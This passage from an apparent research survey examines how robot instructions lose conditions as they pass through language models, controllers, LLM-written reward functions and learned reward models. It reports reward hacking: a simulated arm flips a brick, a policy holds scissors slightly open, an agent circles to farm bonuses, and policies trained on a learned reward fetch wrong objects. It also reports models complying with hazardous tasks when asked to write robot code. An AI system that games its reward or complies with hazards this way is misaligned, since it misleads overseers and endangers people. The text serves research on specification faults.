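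### What the controller can detect

A controller can detect some bad specifications because they leave the optimisation with no solution. Suppose the owner wants the mug at the end of the counter within one second, and the objective layer makes both the deadline and the spill limit hard constraints. A one-second trip needs a peak acceleration of 4.62 m/s², nearly twice the spill limit, so no motion satisfies both constraints and the solver reports the problem as infeasible. The robot could then tell the owner that the two conditions conflict.

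Soft penalties remove that signal because the solver reports success even when the controller misses the deadline or exceeds the spill limit. If the deadline is hard and the spill limit is soft, the controller finds a one-second trip that spills the coffee; if these are reversed, it delivers the coffee late without spilling it. Engineers often have good reason to soften constraints, since a controller that finds no solution halfway through a movement must still send commands to the motors. But choosing which constraint to soften also determines which of the owner's wishes the controller will sacrifice when it can't satisfy them all.

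Infeasibility can also show that different readings of an instruction conflict. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) has a language model translate the same requirement into temporal logic several times and groups formulas that mean the same thing. It combines the most frequent meanings into one specification and looks for a controller that satisfies them all. If there is one, the robot can act without determining which of those readings the person intended. If there isn't, the system does not act. Combining more readings makes it more likely that the intended one is included, but also more likely that no controller can satisfy them all. The combined specification will still lack any condition that is missing from every reading.

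How a solver stops can also be informative. In the PLUTO tests, the solver returned a trajectory for all 50 requests and never reported infeasibility, as expected, since the researchers had checked beforehand that every request was achievable. But it stopped before meeting its optimality conditions in eight cases, including all three failures. Brosius and colleagues suggest looking more closely when this happens. They also note that a trajectory can satisfy a constraint that does not match what the user meant.

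NARRATE's controller moves on to the next step when the cost is low enough, when the cost has almost stopped changing, or when time runs out. A cost that stops changing while it is still high is a similar warning sign. It probably means that the step has failed or that its cost terms conflict, but the controller proceeds as if the step were finished.

A further sign is saturation, in which a quantity stays at its limit. In the heater experiments, Pershing and colleagues found that limits on the heaters could leave a lasting gap between the temperature and its target. A controller could report that the heater has been at its maximum for some time and the temperature still hasn't reached the target. Saturation is harder to interpret for the mug, because a controller that minimises time will always reach some limit, whether on the strength of the arm or the movement of the coffee. Reaching a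 limit therefore doesn't show that the limit is the right one.

Other software can check a motion before the robot carries it out. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (Hong, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes a kitchen system that sends the robot only motions that are within the arm's reach and avoid collisions in a reconstructed model of the scene. These checks catch plans that read well but are physically impossible, though the 0.68-second trip with the mug could pass both checks.

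*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi and Vishnunandan, 2026) describes software that extracts safety-relevant properties from the command itself and rejects commands that fail a fixed set of rules. It breaks the remaining commands down into conditions that must hold throughout, conditions that must hold before a step, and conditions that should stop the robot. In tests that included 230 benchmark tasks, it accepted far fewer defective commands than the alternatives while still accepting most harmless ones. Such a system could add a limit on the mug's acceleration, but only if it first recognises that the mug is full and that this matters.

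### Why a missing term gives no warning

Leaving out a constraint never makes a solvable problem unsolvable, and the same is true of leaving a clause out of a temporal logic formula. When the controller minimises a cost, the omission also makes the result look better. Without the spill limit, the best time for the mug, which is the cost here, falls from 1.37 to 0.68 seconds. The solver still converges and satisfies every constraint it was given.

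The same is true of a missing penalty. Penalties can only add to a cost, so removing one never raises the minimum. An engineer who compared two versions of the objective by final cost would prefer the one without the penalty.

A motion can be possible and serve the task but still be unsafe. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) makes this point about tabletop robots, where further safety requirements can arise from how a task interacts with the objects around it. Moving a mug is harmless on an empty counter, but a spill matters more if there is a laptop beside the mug's path. The instruction doesn't mention the laptop, and the laptop affects the cost only if some layer adds a term for it.

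Feedback doesn't make up for a missing term either, because when a model predictive controller replans, it corrects only the quantities that appear in its objective or constraints. If these include the position of the mug but not the coffee, the controller will continue along the same path after the first splash, because the spill doesn't change the score of any remaining motion.

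## Rewards for training a policy

A policy trains for millions of steps before it runs on the robot. If the reward has a small gap, so that some unwanted behaviour scores as well as the wanted one, training has millions of chances to come across that behaviour, and reinforces it when it does. People often see the result only when training has finished. By contrast, if an arm under model predictive control does something odd, an engineer sees it within seconds and can change the cost function.

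In 2017 Ivaylo Popov and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. One version of the reward depended on the height of the red brick's underside, which stacking raises. The arm learned to flip the red brick over instead. Flipping puts the underside about one brick's height above the table, as stacking does, so it earns about the same reward, and it is much easier. This was a specification error, since the arm did very well at what the reward measured.

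### How Eureka writes a reward

People mostly write rewards by trial and error. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they worked this way, and 89% said that the rewards they ended up with were not the best possible. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, handed the trial and error to a language model, GPT-4. Their system works in a loop:

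1. GPT-4 receives a sentence or a paragraph about the task, such as "To open the cabinet door". It also receives the part of the simulator's source code that shows what the reward can measure, such as joint angles and object positions.
2. It writes 16 candidate reward functions in Python. Each returns a total and the value of every term in it.
3. Software trains a separate policy on each candidate that runs without crashing.
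4. A fitness function, which people wrote in advance, scores each trained policy.
5. Software picks the candidate whose policy scored highest and summarises in text how the score and each term changed during training. GPT-4 receives the candidate and the summary and writes 16 new versions.

The loop runs for five rounds, and the researchers ran it from scratch five times per task, generating up to 400 candidate rewards for each task. The goal is to find the reward R that maximises F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy trained on R and F is the fitness function.

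The summary in the last step lets the model repair badly scaled terms. One reward for a running humanoid had terms for forward speed and upright posture. During training the speed term rose from about 1 to more than 200, while the posture term stayed near 3.3, so posture hardly mattered. The prompt included instructions to rescale terms that were much larger than the rest and to change or drop terms that never varied. GPT-4 rescaled both terms and added a penalty for energy use, and the fitness score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. When Ma and colleagues reported only the fitness score, without figures for individual terms, the average result on nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

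Iteration repairs only faults that lower the fitness score. In another of the published examples, a simulated hand had to turn an object to a target orientation, and GPT-4 added a penalty for spinning it too fast. The code subtracts exp(−10 × (speed − 5)) from the reward whenever the speed exceeds 5. Just above that threshold, the penalty is almost 1, as large as the whole reward for reaching the target. At a speed of 5.1 it is 0.37, and at 6 it is almost zero. The formula therefore penalises slightly fast spinning but barely penalises very fast spinning, the opposite of what GPT-4's explanation describes. The fitness score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, because it counts how many target orientations the hand reaches in a row, whatever the speed. Each score came from a single training run, so the increase may be partly luck, but the higher score gave no grounds for rejecting the faulty term.

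Eureka's rewards beat those written by the researchers who designed the tasks on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, a strong result for a general method with no task-specific prompts. But the same fitness function both selected each of Eureka's rewards and measured its success, so the figure measures how well the system raises a given score, not how well that score matches what someone would want from the instruction.

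### The part of the specification that never passes through language

In Language to Rewards, the tests for success contained unstated defaults, such as how far a drawer had to open, but those tests only measured the result. Eureka uses its fitness functions both to measure the result and to choose the reward, so a default in one of them influences what the robot learns to do. GPT-4 receives the fitness scores but not the formula that produces them.

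Ma and colleagues print each task's text beside its fitness function, and the two often differ. The distances below are presumably in metres.

| What the text asks for | What the fitness function counts | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Pour the water from a kettle into a bucket | The spout is within 0.05 of the bucket | Whether any water leaves the kettle |
| Open a bottle with two hands so that the cap does not fall | The cap is more than 0.03 away | Whether the cap falls |
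| Open the cabinet door | The door's position exceeds 0.39 | How fast or how hard the arm pulls |
| Push two blocks to their goals | One point for both blocks, half a point for the left block alone | The right block, if it arrives alone |
| Make the humanoid run as fast as possible | Progress in each time step | Whether the movement looks like running |

Some of these gaps are harmless simplifications in a benchmark, but they show where a condition can be lost. The bottle text mentions that the cap must not fall, so GPT-4 could write a reward term for it. If that term slowed learning, a candidate without it would score higher and the search would keep that candidate instead. Stating a condition in the instruction therefore gets it into the candidate rewards at best, and selection can still remove it.

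No speaker chose to give the left block half a point. The half point may be a shortcut or a slip by whoever wrote the benchmark, but it biases a search that maximises this score toward the left block.

The text and the fitness function seem to conflict for the door task "DoorOpenInward". The text is an instruction to close an open door, but the fitness function records a success when a distance named after the door handles is greater than 0.5, which, judging by the task's name, means that the door is open. The name was also in GPT-4's prompt, so GPT-4 could have inferred the intended task from it. If it had followed the text instead, its policies would have scored zero, and its prompt included an instruction to rewrite the reward completely in that case. After a few rounds, the loop would probably have found a reward that trains the policy to open the door, and the written instruction would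 not have affected the outcome.

That helps when the sentence is wrong and the fitness function is right. With an instruction from a robot's owner, the sentence is more likely to be right and the fitness function wrong. Nobody has written a fitness function for "Move the mug to the end of the counter, quickly", and whoever writes one has to settle the same open points that arise at any other layer, including how to treat the coffee in the mug.

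### What a safety instruction changed

The original system ran only in simulation. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extended it to train real robots, including a small four-legged one that had to run at 2 metres per second. The researchers expected the original method to do badly here because a policy can often raise its simulated score by straining the motors or moving unnaturally. A search based only on that score will therefore favour rewards without safety terms. To address this, they added safety instructions to the task text, and they also tested what happened without them.

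| | Task alone | Task with safety instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Run forward at exactly 2 m/s | The same, and be steady, keep the torso level and near a height of 0.34 m, move the legs smoothly and avoid the joints' limits |
| Resulting reward | Speed, minus penalties for abrupt actions and for rotation of the body | Speed × height × levelness × joint limits × smoothness |
| Speed in simulation | 1.83 m/s | 1.70 m/s |
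| Speed on the real robot | 0 m/s | 1.21 m/s |

Without the safety instruction, the simulated robot ran on three feet with its hip dragging on the ground. The real robot fell on its face at the starting line. The simulator partly caused this failure, because it allowed a gait that doesn't work on a real floor. But the reward also had no term penalizing the gait, which the researchers would not have accepted as running.

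The fitness function favors the dragging gait because it scores only how close the forward speed v is to 2 m/s. Each moment earns exp(−(v − 2)² / 0.25) points, so the dragging gait would earn 0.89 at a steady 1.83 m/s, while the other gait would earn 0.70 at a steady 1.70 m/s. The same function chose the winning reward in both conditions, so the instruction must have worked by changing which candidates GPT-4 wrote. A fast candidate without safety terms could still have won if GPT-4 had written one.

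How the reward combined its terms probably mattered too. When terms are added, as in the first column, a policy can make up for poor posture with more speed. When they are multiplied, a posture factor of 0.1 cuts the whole reward to a tenth at any speed, so each condition is much harder to trade away. The model multiplied them although the text didn't specify this, and another run of the same prompt might have produced a sum.

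Listing the objectives before anyone writes a reward term supplies missing constraints, which iteration alone cannot do if the fitness function ignores them. But the list covers only the constraints its writers think of, and these writers were experts. An ordinary owner would not know that this robot's torso belongs 0.34 metres above the floor. For a task in which the robot balanced on a yoga ball, the instruction was already partway to being code, since it included a scale of about 0.00001 for any penalty on motor torque.

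The comparison covers one task with three training runs per condition. Ma and colleagues also left out domain randomisation to isolate the effect of the instruction. Domain randomisation varies friction, mass and other physical properties during training so that the policy works on a real floor. With both the instruction and randomisation, the real robot averaged 1.66 m/s, compared with 1.32 m/s for an earlier setup designed by people.

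### Rewards that add up at every step

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied faults in rewards written by a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of their tasks were grid worlds, simple games in which an agent moves from square to square. In DoorKey, for example, the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The game gives a reward only at the goal, which an untrained agent rarely reaches, so the language model wrote extra rewards for progress toward it.

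One reward function gave an agent 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes. Wang and colleagues call this fault reward flooding.

Even this small bonus can make walking in circles worth more than reaching the goal. The training method discounts future rewards, so a point one step later counts 0.99 times as much. If the agent could walk forward for ever, its bonuses would be worth 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2 points. Real circles are worth slightly less than this because the agent also has to turn. The game gives at most 1 point for the goal, and reaching it ends the episode. A route of 30 forward steps to the goal is therefore worth about 0.52 points in bonuses and 0.74 for the goal, or 1.26 in total. Walking forward for ever is worth more than reaching the goal for any bonus above 0.01 per step, however short the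 route. A controller that plans only a few steps ahead and has the goal within reach would take the point, because it would not count the bonuses from the next several hundred steps.

The other common fault was misunderstanding the software, such as using the wrong number for an action or reading a value the game did not provide. These errors came from an incomplete description of the game, and the checks found none when the prompt included a full description. A third, rarer fault was setting bonuses too small to guide the agent.

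As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose diagnosing the reward after a short trial run. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds in fewer than 20% of episodes, the software warns the language model that the agent may be collecting bonuses without finishing the task. Another rule checks for bonuses that are too weak. The model then revises the reward, up to three times. The table shows average success rates over ten training runs.

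| Task | No added reward | First attempt | After diagnosis and revision | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, large grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The gains on the first two tasks were large. On the other two, the agent did better with no added reward, so adding a plausible reward can hurt performance. On the large DoorKey grid, almost all the variation between runs came from which reward function the model happened to write, rather than from training.

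It is less clear that the diagnosis caused the improvement. When the model received only the success rate, the average reward and a request to improve, it reached 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes, but no diagnosis of the model's own reward, raised these figures to 87.6% and 70.7%. Wang and colleagues also ran a stricter comparison, in which the first attempt was given the list and a full description of the game. They tested three language models on two tasks, and revision had no statistically reliable benefit in any of the six cases after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Most of the improvement may come from telling a model beforehand which mistakes to avoid.

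The warning about bonuses also gave false alarms. In a small test with three runs per condition, switching it off raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, presumably because the model no longer "repaired" rewards that were working. The rule also requires a count of successes, which the game supplies. The diagnosis can detect a mismatch between the reward and the test for success, but not between that test and what the person wants.

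### Terms that belong to the task and mislead anyway

A reward term can also look relevant to a task but fail to teach it. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples with a pair of simulated hands. In the first, the hands had to lift a pot, and a language model included the pot's upward speed in the reward. Speed is related to lifting, but it fluctuates from moment to moment while the hands are in contact with the pot, and the learning collapsed. In the second, the hands had to open a pair of scissors, and the reward included a term for the scissors being open. The policy held them slightly open and collected that reward without completing the task.

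Only the scissors task clearly repeats the pattern of the Lego brick, where a policy earns a high reward without doing what the person wanted. The pot is closer to a failure of learning, since the policy didn't collect much reward either. The two failures need different fixes, because smoothing can fix a noisy reward term but would not stop a policy from holding the scissors slightly open.

Yang and colleagues try to identify misleading reward terms in advance. They took three to eight terms per task from rewards that Eureka and a similar system had written, combined them with many different weights, trained policies on the combinations and recorded the fitness scores. From these data they estimated which terms cause success and which only accompany it. For a new task, the language model receives these estimates and leaves out the misleading terms. Yang and colleagues report that rewards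 written this way in one pass do as well as those from systems that revise their rewards repeatedly.

In their data, however, success means a high fitness score. If the score measures only where a mug ends up, a term that keeps coffee in the mug does not raise it. The term could then appear to have no effect on success, and the language model might leave it out. The method removes terms that distract from the fitness function, and these can include conditions that the function omits.

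### Comparing rewards too early

Eureka trains a policy from scratch on every candidate reward, which takes a lot of compute. Comparing candidates in short trials takes less, but Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show in *RHYVE* that the outcome of these trials depends on how good the policy already is. They paused training at several points, copied the policy, trained each copy a little further on a different reward, and tested all the copies with the same measure of success.

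The main task was opening a cabinet with a robot arm. One candidate reward gave frequent signals about early progress, and another was more faithful to the task. While the policy was still weak, the comparisons were unstable or favoured the first reward. Later, they consistently favoured the more faithful one. A weak policy rarely comes close to opening the cabinet, so it can learn little from a reward that depends on doing so.

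The best results came from using both. The figures are average scores for success over eight training runs.

| Training | Best score during training | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Short start on the early-progress reward, then the faithful one | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| A start twice as long, then the faithful one | 0.233 | 0.089 |

Results varied a lot between runs, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that a short start is best in general. When the rewards came from a language model, the benefit depended on the set of candidates. The same short start raised the best score from 0.211 to 0.639 in one set, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 in another.

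Checking that a reward matches the instruction therefore does not show that a robot can learn from it. The opposite mistake, choosing a reward because it is easy to learn from even though it does not match the instruction, is more serious for specification. An engineer can make this mistake by comparing candidate rewards in short early trials, then training to the end on the one that is easiest to learn from. In the cabinet task, this would produce a policy that is very good at early progress.

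### Feedback from people who watch the result

Ma and colleagues also ran Eureka without a fitness function. They asked for a humanoid that runs, and after each round of training a person described in ordinary words what was wrong. GPT-4 wrote one new reward per round instead of 16.

After one round the person wrote that the robot moved like a duck, with alternating legs but a very low torso. GPT-4 rewarded height and penalised a torso below 1.0, presumably in metres. The next policy hopped on one foot. GPT-4 added a penalty for uneven use of the legs but dropped the low-torso penalty, and the person had to ask for it back. Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students who had not worked on the project two videos in random order, one of this robot and one of the best robot from the ordinary loop. A large majority preferred the robot trained with feedback, although it ran a little slower.

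This kind of feedback supplies conditions that nobody thought to state, because people can see that a duck walk is wrong without knowing which reward term caused it. However, each remark requires a full training run and covers only what the latest video showed.

Watching the behaviour also leaves faults in the code undetected. The printed rewards contain a penalty for having both feet off the ground. The code adds up the sensor readings of all the simulated robots that train in parallel and subtracts the same total from each robot's reward, so a robot's own jumps hardly affect its score. This line remains in the final version. The person never mentioned it in their comments and had no reason to, since a video doesn't show which terms of a reward are working. If the final policy doesn't jump, other terms may be preventing it, and a small change to those could bring the jumping back.

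### Reward models that judge a video

A reward written as code needs measurements such as the exact position of a mug, which are available in a simulator but not in a real kitchen. A reward model can use camera video instead. It is a trained network that scores how well the robot's behaviour in the video fulfils the text instruction. In training, it replaces both the reward code and the fitness function, so no one has to write a formula for each task. The instruction then shapes the policy directly through the model's scores, and any error in how the model matches words to images becomes part of the objective.

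*RoboReward* (2026), a data set and benchmark for such models, includes tests that isolate this matching by pairing videos of successful robots with altered instructions that the behaviour does not fulfil. A model that gives a high score to any neat, finished movement fails these tests. None of the general vision-language models it evaluated was reliable across all the tasks.

Training a policy will expose such weaknesses even if no one designs a test for them. In *CriticHack* (October 2026), training against a learned reward raised both the success rate and the rate of wrong-object failures. The wrong-object failure rate was 9.2 percentage points higher than for policies trained on the true reward.

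Both rates can rise because a robot at the start of training fails mostly by not finishing anything. Suppose that in a hypothetical set of 100 trials it brings the right object 30 times, the wrong one 10 times and nothing 60 times. If training teaches it to grasp firmly and finish the movement, the numbers might become 55, 25 and 20. Someone who measured only the success rate would see a large improvement and miss that the robot now brings the wrong object more than twice as often. The comparison with the true reward makes the real finding informative, because better grasping alone should help both policies. The additional errors point to the learned reward, which must sometimes have given credit for the wrong object.

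*RoboRMBench* (September 2026) tested whether rephrasing the instruction changes the score of the same trajectory. "Move the mug to the end of the counter" and "Put the mug at the far end of the worktop" can describe the same wish, so one video should get the same score with either sentence. If one wording lowers every score by the same amount, and all episodes are equally long, the ranking of behaviours stays the same and training would lead to the same policy. However, a system that stops when the score passes a fixed threshold would still stop too early or too late. If the wording changes which of two videos scores higher, training would lead to a different policy.

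More training data can make a reward model better at matching objects and less sensitive to synonyms, but it would not resolve ambiguity in the instruction. If there are two mugs on the counter, a video that ends with either one delivered fits the owner's instruction, so a model that scores both videos highly is correct. Training will then favour whichever mug is easier to move, perhaps the nearer one or the one with its handle towards the gripper. Spilled coffee lowers the score only if the camera shows it and the model scores spills as part of the task.

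## How an error passes from one layer to the next

Each layer fills some of the gaps in an instruction, and the next layer works from the result, so an instruction can go wrong even if every layer works as designed. Suppose the owner says "Move the mug to the end of the counter, quickly" and means the empty mug. A language model chooses the objects and writes a cost function for a model predictive controller. In the table, "stated" means the owner gave a detail, "inferred" means a layer worked it out from evidence, and "defaulted" means a layer filled it in without evidence of what the owner wanted.

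| Layer | What it settles | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | What to do | Move a mug to an end of the counter | Stated |
| Language model | Which mug | mug_1, the first of two on the list, which is full | Defaulted |
| Language model | Which end | The right end, because a sink takes up the left | Inferred |
| Language model | What "quickly" applies to | The movement, not the start | Inferred |
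| Planner | Grasp and stopping point | Lift by the handle, stop 10 cm from the edge | Defaulted |
| Objective | What to minimise | Total time | Inferred from "quickly" |
| Objective | Top acceleration | 10 m/s², the limit of the arm | Defaulted |
| Objective | Keeping the coffee in | No term | Absent |
| Controller | The motion | 0.68 seconds from start to stop | Computed from the rows above |

The motors follow the computed motion accurately. The mug arrives upright at the right end, but its coffee spills on the way, as the earlier calculation for this motion predicts. If software then checks the goal on(mug_1, counter_end), the check returns "true".

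### One value and no alternatives

The planner receives the call pick(mug_1). It would receive the same call if the owner had said "the full one", if the model had followed the owner's glance, or if the model had taken the first item on a list. The interface between the two layers passes on the chosen object but not the reason for the choice, so the planner can't distinguish a requirement from a guess.

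Losing track of which values the owner specified and which an earlier layer added matters most when a later layer runs into difficulty. If an earlier layer chose a spot 10 cm from the edge and a plate is already there, the planner may push the plate aside or report failure, even though the owner would have been happy with 20 cm. If a controller has to relax one of two conflicting conditions, it may relax the one the owner asked for and keep the one a layer added. Labeling each number or name with its source could preserve the distinction.

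Engineers have good reasons to pass a single value to the next layer. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that first explores a simulated home and collects facts such as inside(apple, fridge). It accepts a fact about an object's location only if several viewpoints or a successful interaction support it. The agent then "commits to a point estimate", a single description of the scene, and plans from that alone. This makes planning much simpler, and the agent completed 90% to 99.5% of tasks, depending on the model and the test suite. But if the first stage overlooks a fork that blends into the tabletop, the planner cannot recover it.

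### Interfaces that keep the alternatives

Some systems do pass several possibilities to the next layer. The language model planner in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) keeps several candidate next steps. The system in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) keeps a probability for each goal the user might have. For example, it has a language model play a person who wants cocoa, then one who wants noodles, and compares how likely each would be to say "I'd like something sweet".

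Tang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Tru-POMDP*, tested whether a planner benefits from such a list. Their language model proposes sets of objects that might satisfy a vague instruction, then a destination for each object, then likely locations for any that are out of sight. Each combination gets a weight, and the planner picks the action with the best expected result across all of them. When the robot opens a cupboard and finds no cups, the software removes every combination that had cups there.

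On 300 simulated kitchen tasks, results dropped substantially when Tang and colleagues kept only the most likely combination. They dropped further when the language model wrote the whole list of combinations at once, because many of its guesses were poor. Results were worst when a language model, rather than the planner's search, chose the next action from the weighted list. So alternatives helped only when they were good and the next layer could calculate with them. The language model also received a list of the wrong goals the robot had already tried. In a home, the owner would have to supply that information.

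Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language*, had a language model keep a running record of what a four-legged robot had confirmed, only guessed, ruled out or was still uncertain about. The robot completed 13 of 15 real tasks, such as finding the barrel with hazardous contents. A planner that treated the first match on its map as correct completed three. That planner also could not look again and revise its plan, so the comparison doesn't show how much the record itself contributed. The extra checking roughly doubled the average time per task, from 115 to 223 seconds.

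An interface can also pass on an uncertainty estimate that doesn't affect whether the robot acts. *D-World* (2026) attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to each short stretch of motion and passes it to the perception software, but the value "does not gate execution", so the robot moves even when confidence is low. The value estimates only whether the motion will achieve the outcome the plan expects, so it could be 0.99 for delivering mug_1 even if mug_1 is the wrong mug.

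In other systems, the alternative readings are lost before they reach the interface. *Masked IRL* (2025) includes a step that uses a demonstration to rewrite an ambiguous command as one or more clear ones. This step produced an average of 1.12 candidates per command, with an accuracy of 76.4%. The layer below gains little from being able to accept several readings if it nearly always receives only one.

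### How small errors add up

Suppose an instruction leaves four gaps and a robot fills each one correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the robot gets all four right in about 66% of instructions (0.9⁴ = 0.656). With ten gaps, the number listed for the mug, it gets them all right in about 35%. To get all four right in 90% of instructions, the robot would have to fill each gap correctly 97.4% of the time.

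Real errors are seldom independent. The share of instructions that come out wholly right can range from 60%, if no two errors ever occur in the same instruction, to 90%, if one misunderstanding causes all four. The 66% for independent errors is therefore towards the pessimistic end, and shared causes will usually raise it. However, when errors share a cause, an instruction that goes wrong tends to go wrong in several ways at once.

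The gaps can also interact. The missing spill term did harm only because an earlier layer had chosen the full mug. A false fact can spread in the same way. *BrainMem* (2026) reports that an agent's perception errors occasionally caused a cascade of reasoning failures. In *RoboAgent* (2026), the step that summarises past actions sometimes passed a false account of them to later planning, though this caused only 1% of failures. As long as each gap has a 90% chance of a correct answer when all the earlier answers are correct, such cascades don't change the 66% chance that every answer is correct, but they make the outcome worse in the other 34% of cases.

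During execution, chained steps can fail more often than they would if their errors were independent. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, trained a network that succeeded in 80% of short kitchen tasks in simulation. When a language model chained such tasks together, the system succeeded in 19 of 100 attempts at longer tasks, which averaged 4.55 steps. If each step had an independent 80% chance, at least 36% should have succeeded. The steps may have been harder than the short tasks, but there was also a problem between layers. The robot often drove to the correct counter but stopped where its arm could not do the next job. It had met the navigation goal, "go to the counter", but that goal did not include a position the arm could work from.

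### What feedback can and cannot repair

Feedback during execution repairs an error when the plan doesn't match the robot's actual surroundings. In an example from *LERa* (2025), a robot has to heat a slice of pizza and plans to open a microwave that is already open. The step fails, a model examines the camera image, and the robot gets a corrected plan.

A misreading sometimes also comes to light because the agent cannot carry it out. In *From Language to Action* (2026), many agents given the instruction "Please put all the objects away into the shelf" tried to put a large television on the shelf. The environment did not allow it, so they reported a failure. If the object had been a framed photograph, they would have put it away and reported success.

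If a robot can achieve a wrong goal, observing its surroundings won't reveal the error. One of the two failures in the tests by Ravichandran and colleagues was of this kind. Someone asked for "something to carry my robot outside", and the system suggested a packing box when the right answer was a cart. More observation would not have corrected this, because a packing box does carry things and camera images would not show that the person wanted wheels.

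Adding a checker doesn't help if it starts from the same reading of the instruction, as the check on mug_1 did. A vision model given the owner's original sentence would also accept mug_1, because either mug fits that sentence.

Program verification proves that a program meets a written specification, but not that the specification matches what was intended. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list passes. The paper also uses 182 cases in which the verifier accepted the program even though the specification did not match the plain-English requirement. The researchers built the test set to have this property, so it shows that such errors can pass verification but doesn't measure how common they are.

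Tests that a model writes for its own work can repeat its mistakes. In one case from *VerifierBench* (2026), a model wrote a checker that required an optional value. The checker passed all the model's own tests because every positive example included that value. It then rejected four of nine correct solutions in a hidden evaluation.

Amster and colleagues used one model to translate the formal specification into English without seeing the original request, and a second to compare the translation with the request. This raised accuracy by 4.2 to 6 percentage points over a single model that received the request, the specification and the same guidance. When the translator could also read the request, accuracy fell by 0.8 to 3 points, presumably because the request influenced the translation. In tests with several judges, which could also read the specification, the advantage was nearly zero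 for the strongest judge. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports a related bias, in which models given faulty code sometimes wrote a specification that matched the code instead of the stated requirement.

For the mug, a translator of this kind might write "carry mug_1 to the right end in the shortest possible time". Someone comparing this with the owner's sentence could ask which mug was meant, but would be less likely to ask about the coffee, which neither text mentions.

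The evidence is mixed on whether a different model would catch what the first one missed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of judge model erred in the same places. But in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16.1% in research tasks and 20.6% in coding tasks. These studies concern written answers, not robot goals. A second model probably helps most when the first has overlooked something in the instruction or the image, and least when both lack the same fact about the household. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) adds that when models consistently make the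 same error, there is no contradiction for software to detect.

### Studies that trace failures to layers

Several groups have sorted robot failures by the stage at which they arose. *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning for General Purpose Service Robots* (Sim, Da Mota Bruno and Hagiwara, September 2026) reports ten tasks run on a real Toyota robot. All ten plans succeeded, but the robot completed only six tasks. The paper illustrates three of the four failures. In one, the camera software did not find a bottle; in another, it did not identify a person within 30 seconds; and in the third, the robot's estimate of its own position drifted. Sim and colleagues conclude that execution is the main remaining bottleneck, but add that ten trials are too few to estimate failure rates.

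This study counted a plan as successful if it was a valid and complete sequence of actions. Its failure categories were recognition, navigation and manipulation, with none for a plan that had the wrong goal. In one successful plan, the robot goes to the dining table in response to the command "Take the cola on the table and pass it to me", although its list of locations also includes a side table. The dining table may well be the right one, but checking that the sequence is valid doesn't confirm that.

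Wang and colleagues used a stricter procedure on their 81 failed attempts. They attributed each failure to the earliest error the robot never recovered from, so if it failed to grasp a cup, they did not also count its failure to put the cup down. Planning accounted for 21% of failures, navigation and the position of the base for 25.9%, and manipulation for 53.1%. Three reviewers agreed on the category in 26 of 30 sampled cases.

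The share of errors attributed to each layer depends heavily on the system and on the categories used. *EmbodiedBench* (2025) attributed only 4% of GPT-4o's errors on a set of household tasks to perception, while *RoboAgent* traced about half of its failures on the same set to errors in finding objects in the image. In *RoboARC* (2026), a set of physical puzzles for robot arms, execution accounted for 38% of the coding agents' failed attempts under standard conditions, planning for 25% and perception for 5%. The boundaries between these categories are also blurred. In two runs of GPT-6 Astra on the same step, the same constraint caused a planning failure in one and an execution failure in the other.

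None of these percentages measures how often a robot pursued the wrong goal. Some studies rule that error out in advance. Albinhassan and colleagues took each goal from the test suite's formal annotation, so their agent never had to interpret a sentence. Most of its remaining failures came from missing or incorrect facts about the scene, as one would expect when the goal is always correct. *ERA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors into perception, reasoning and planning, and determines success from a yes-or-no signal in the simulator. This method might classify a misread instruction as a reasoning error, but it would not detect a condition missing from the simulator's test.

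Attribution studies also examine only failed attempts. If a system scores success against its own interpretation of the instruction, a robot that delivers the wrong mug is recorded as successful, and no reviewer watches the video. When Bagherieh and colleagues tested AMP1, they compared the final scene with both the instruction and the test, which is how they found errors where the scene satisfied only the instruction. A study of specification errors would need to make the same comparison for attempts scored as successes, with the person who gave the instruction as the judge.

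### When a judgement in one layer has no effect in another

A model can have the information needed to avoid an error without that information affecting what it passes on. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (October 2026), Sun, Leet and colleagues gave seven recent models five hazardous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner, and varied only the form of the output.

When a user asked for step-by-step instructions in text, the models refused 73% of requests. When the prompt said the model controlled a robot and asked for its plan in words, they refused 84%. When the models wrote Python for a simulated robot, in the style of Code as Policies, they refused 25%.

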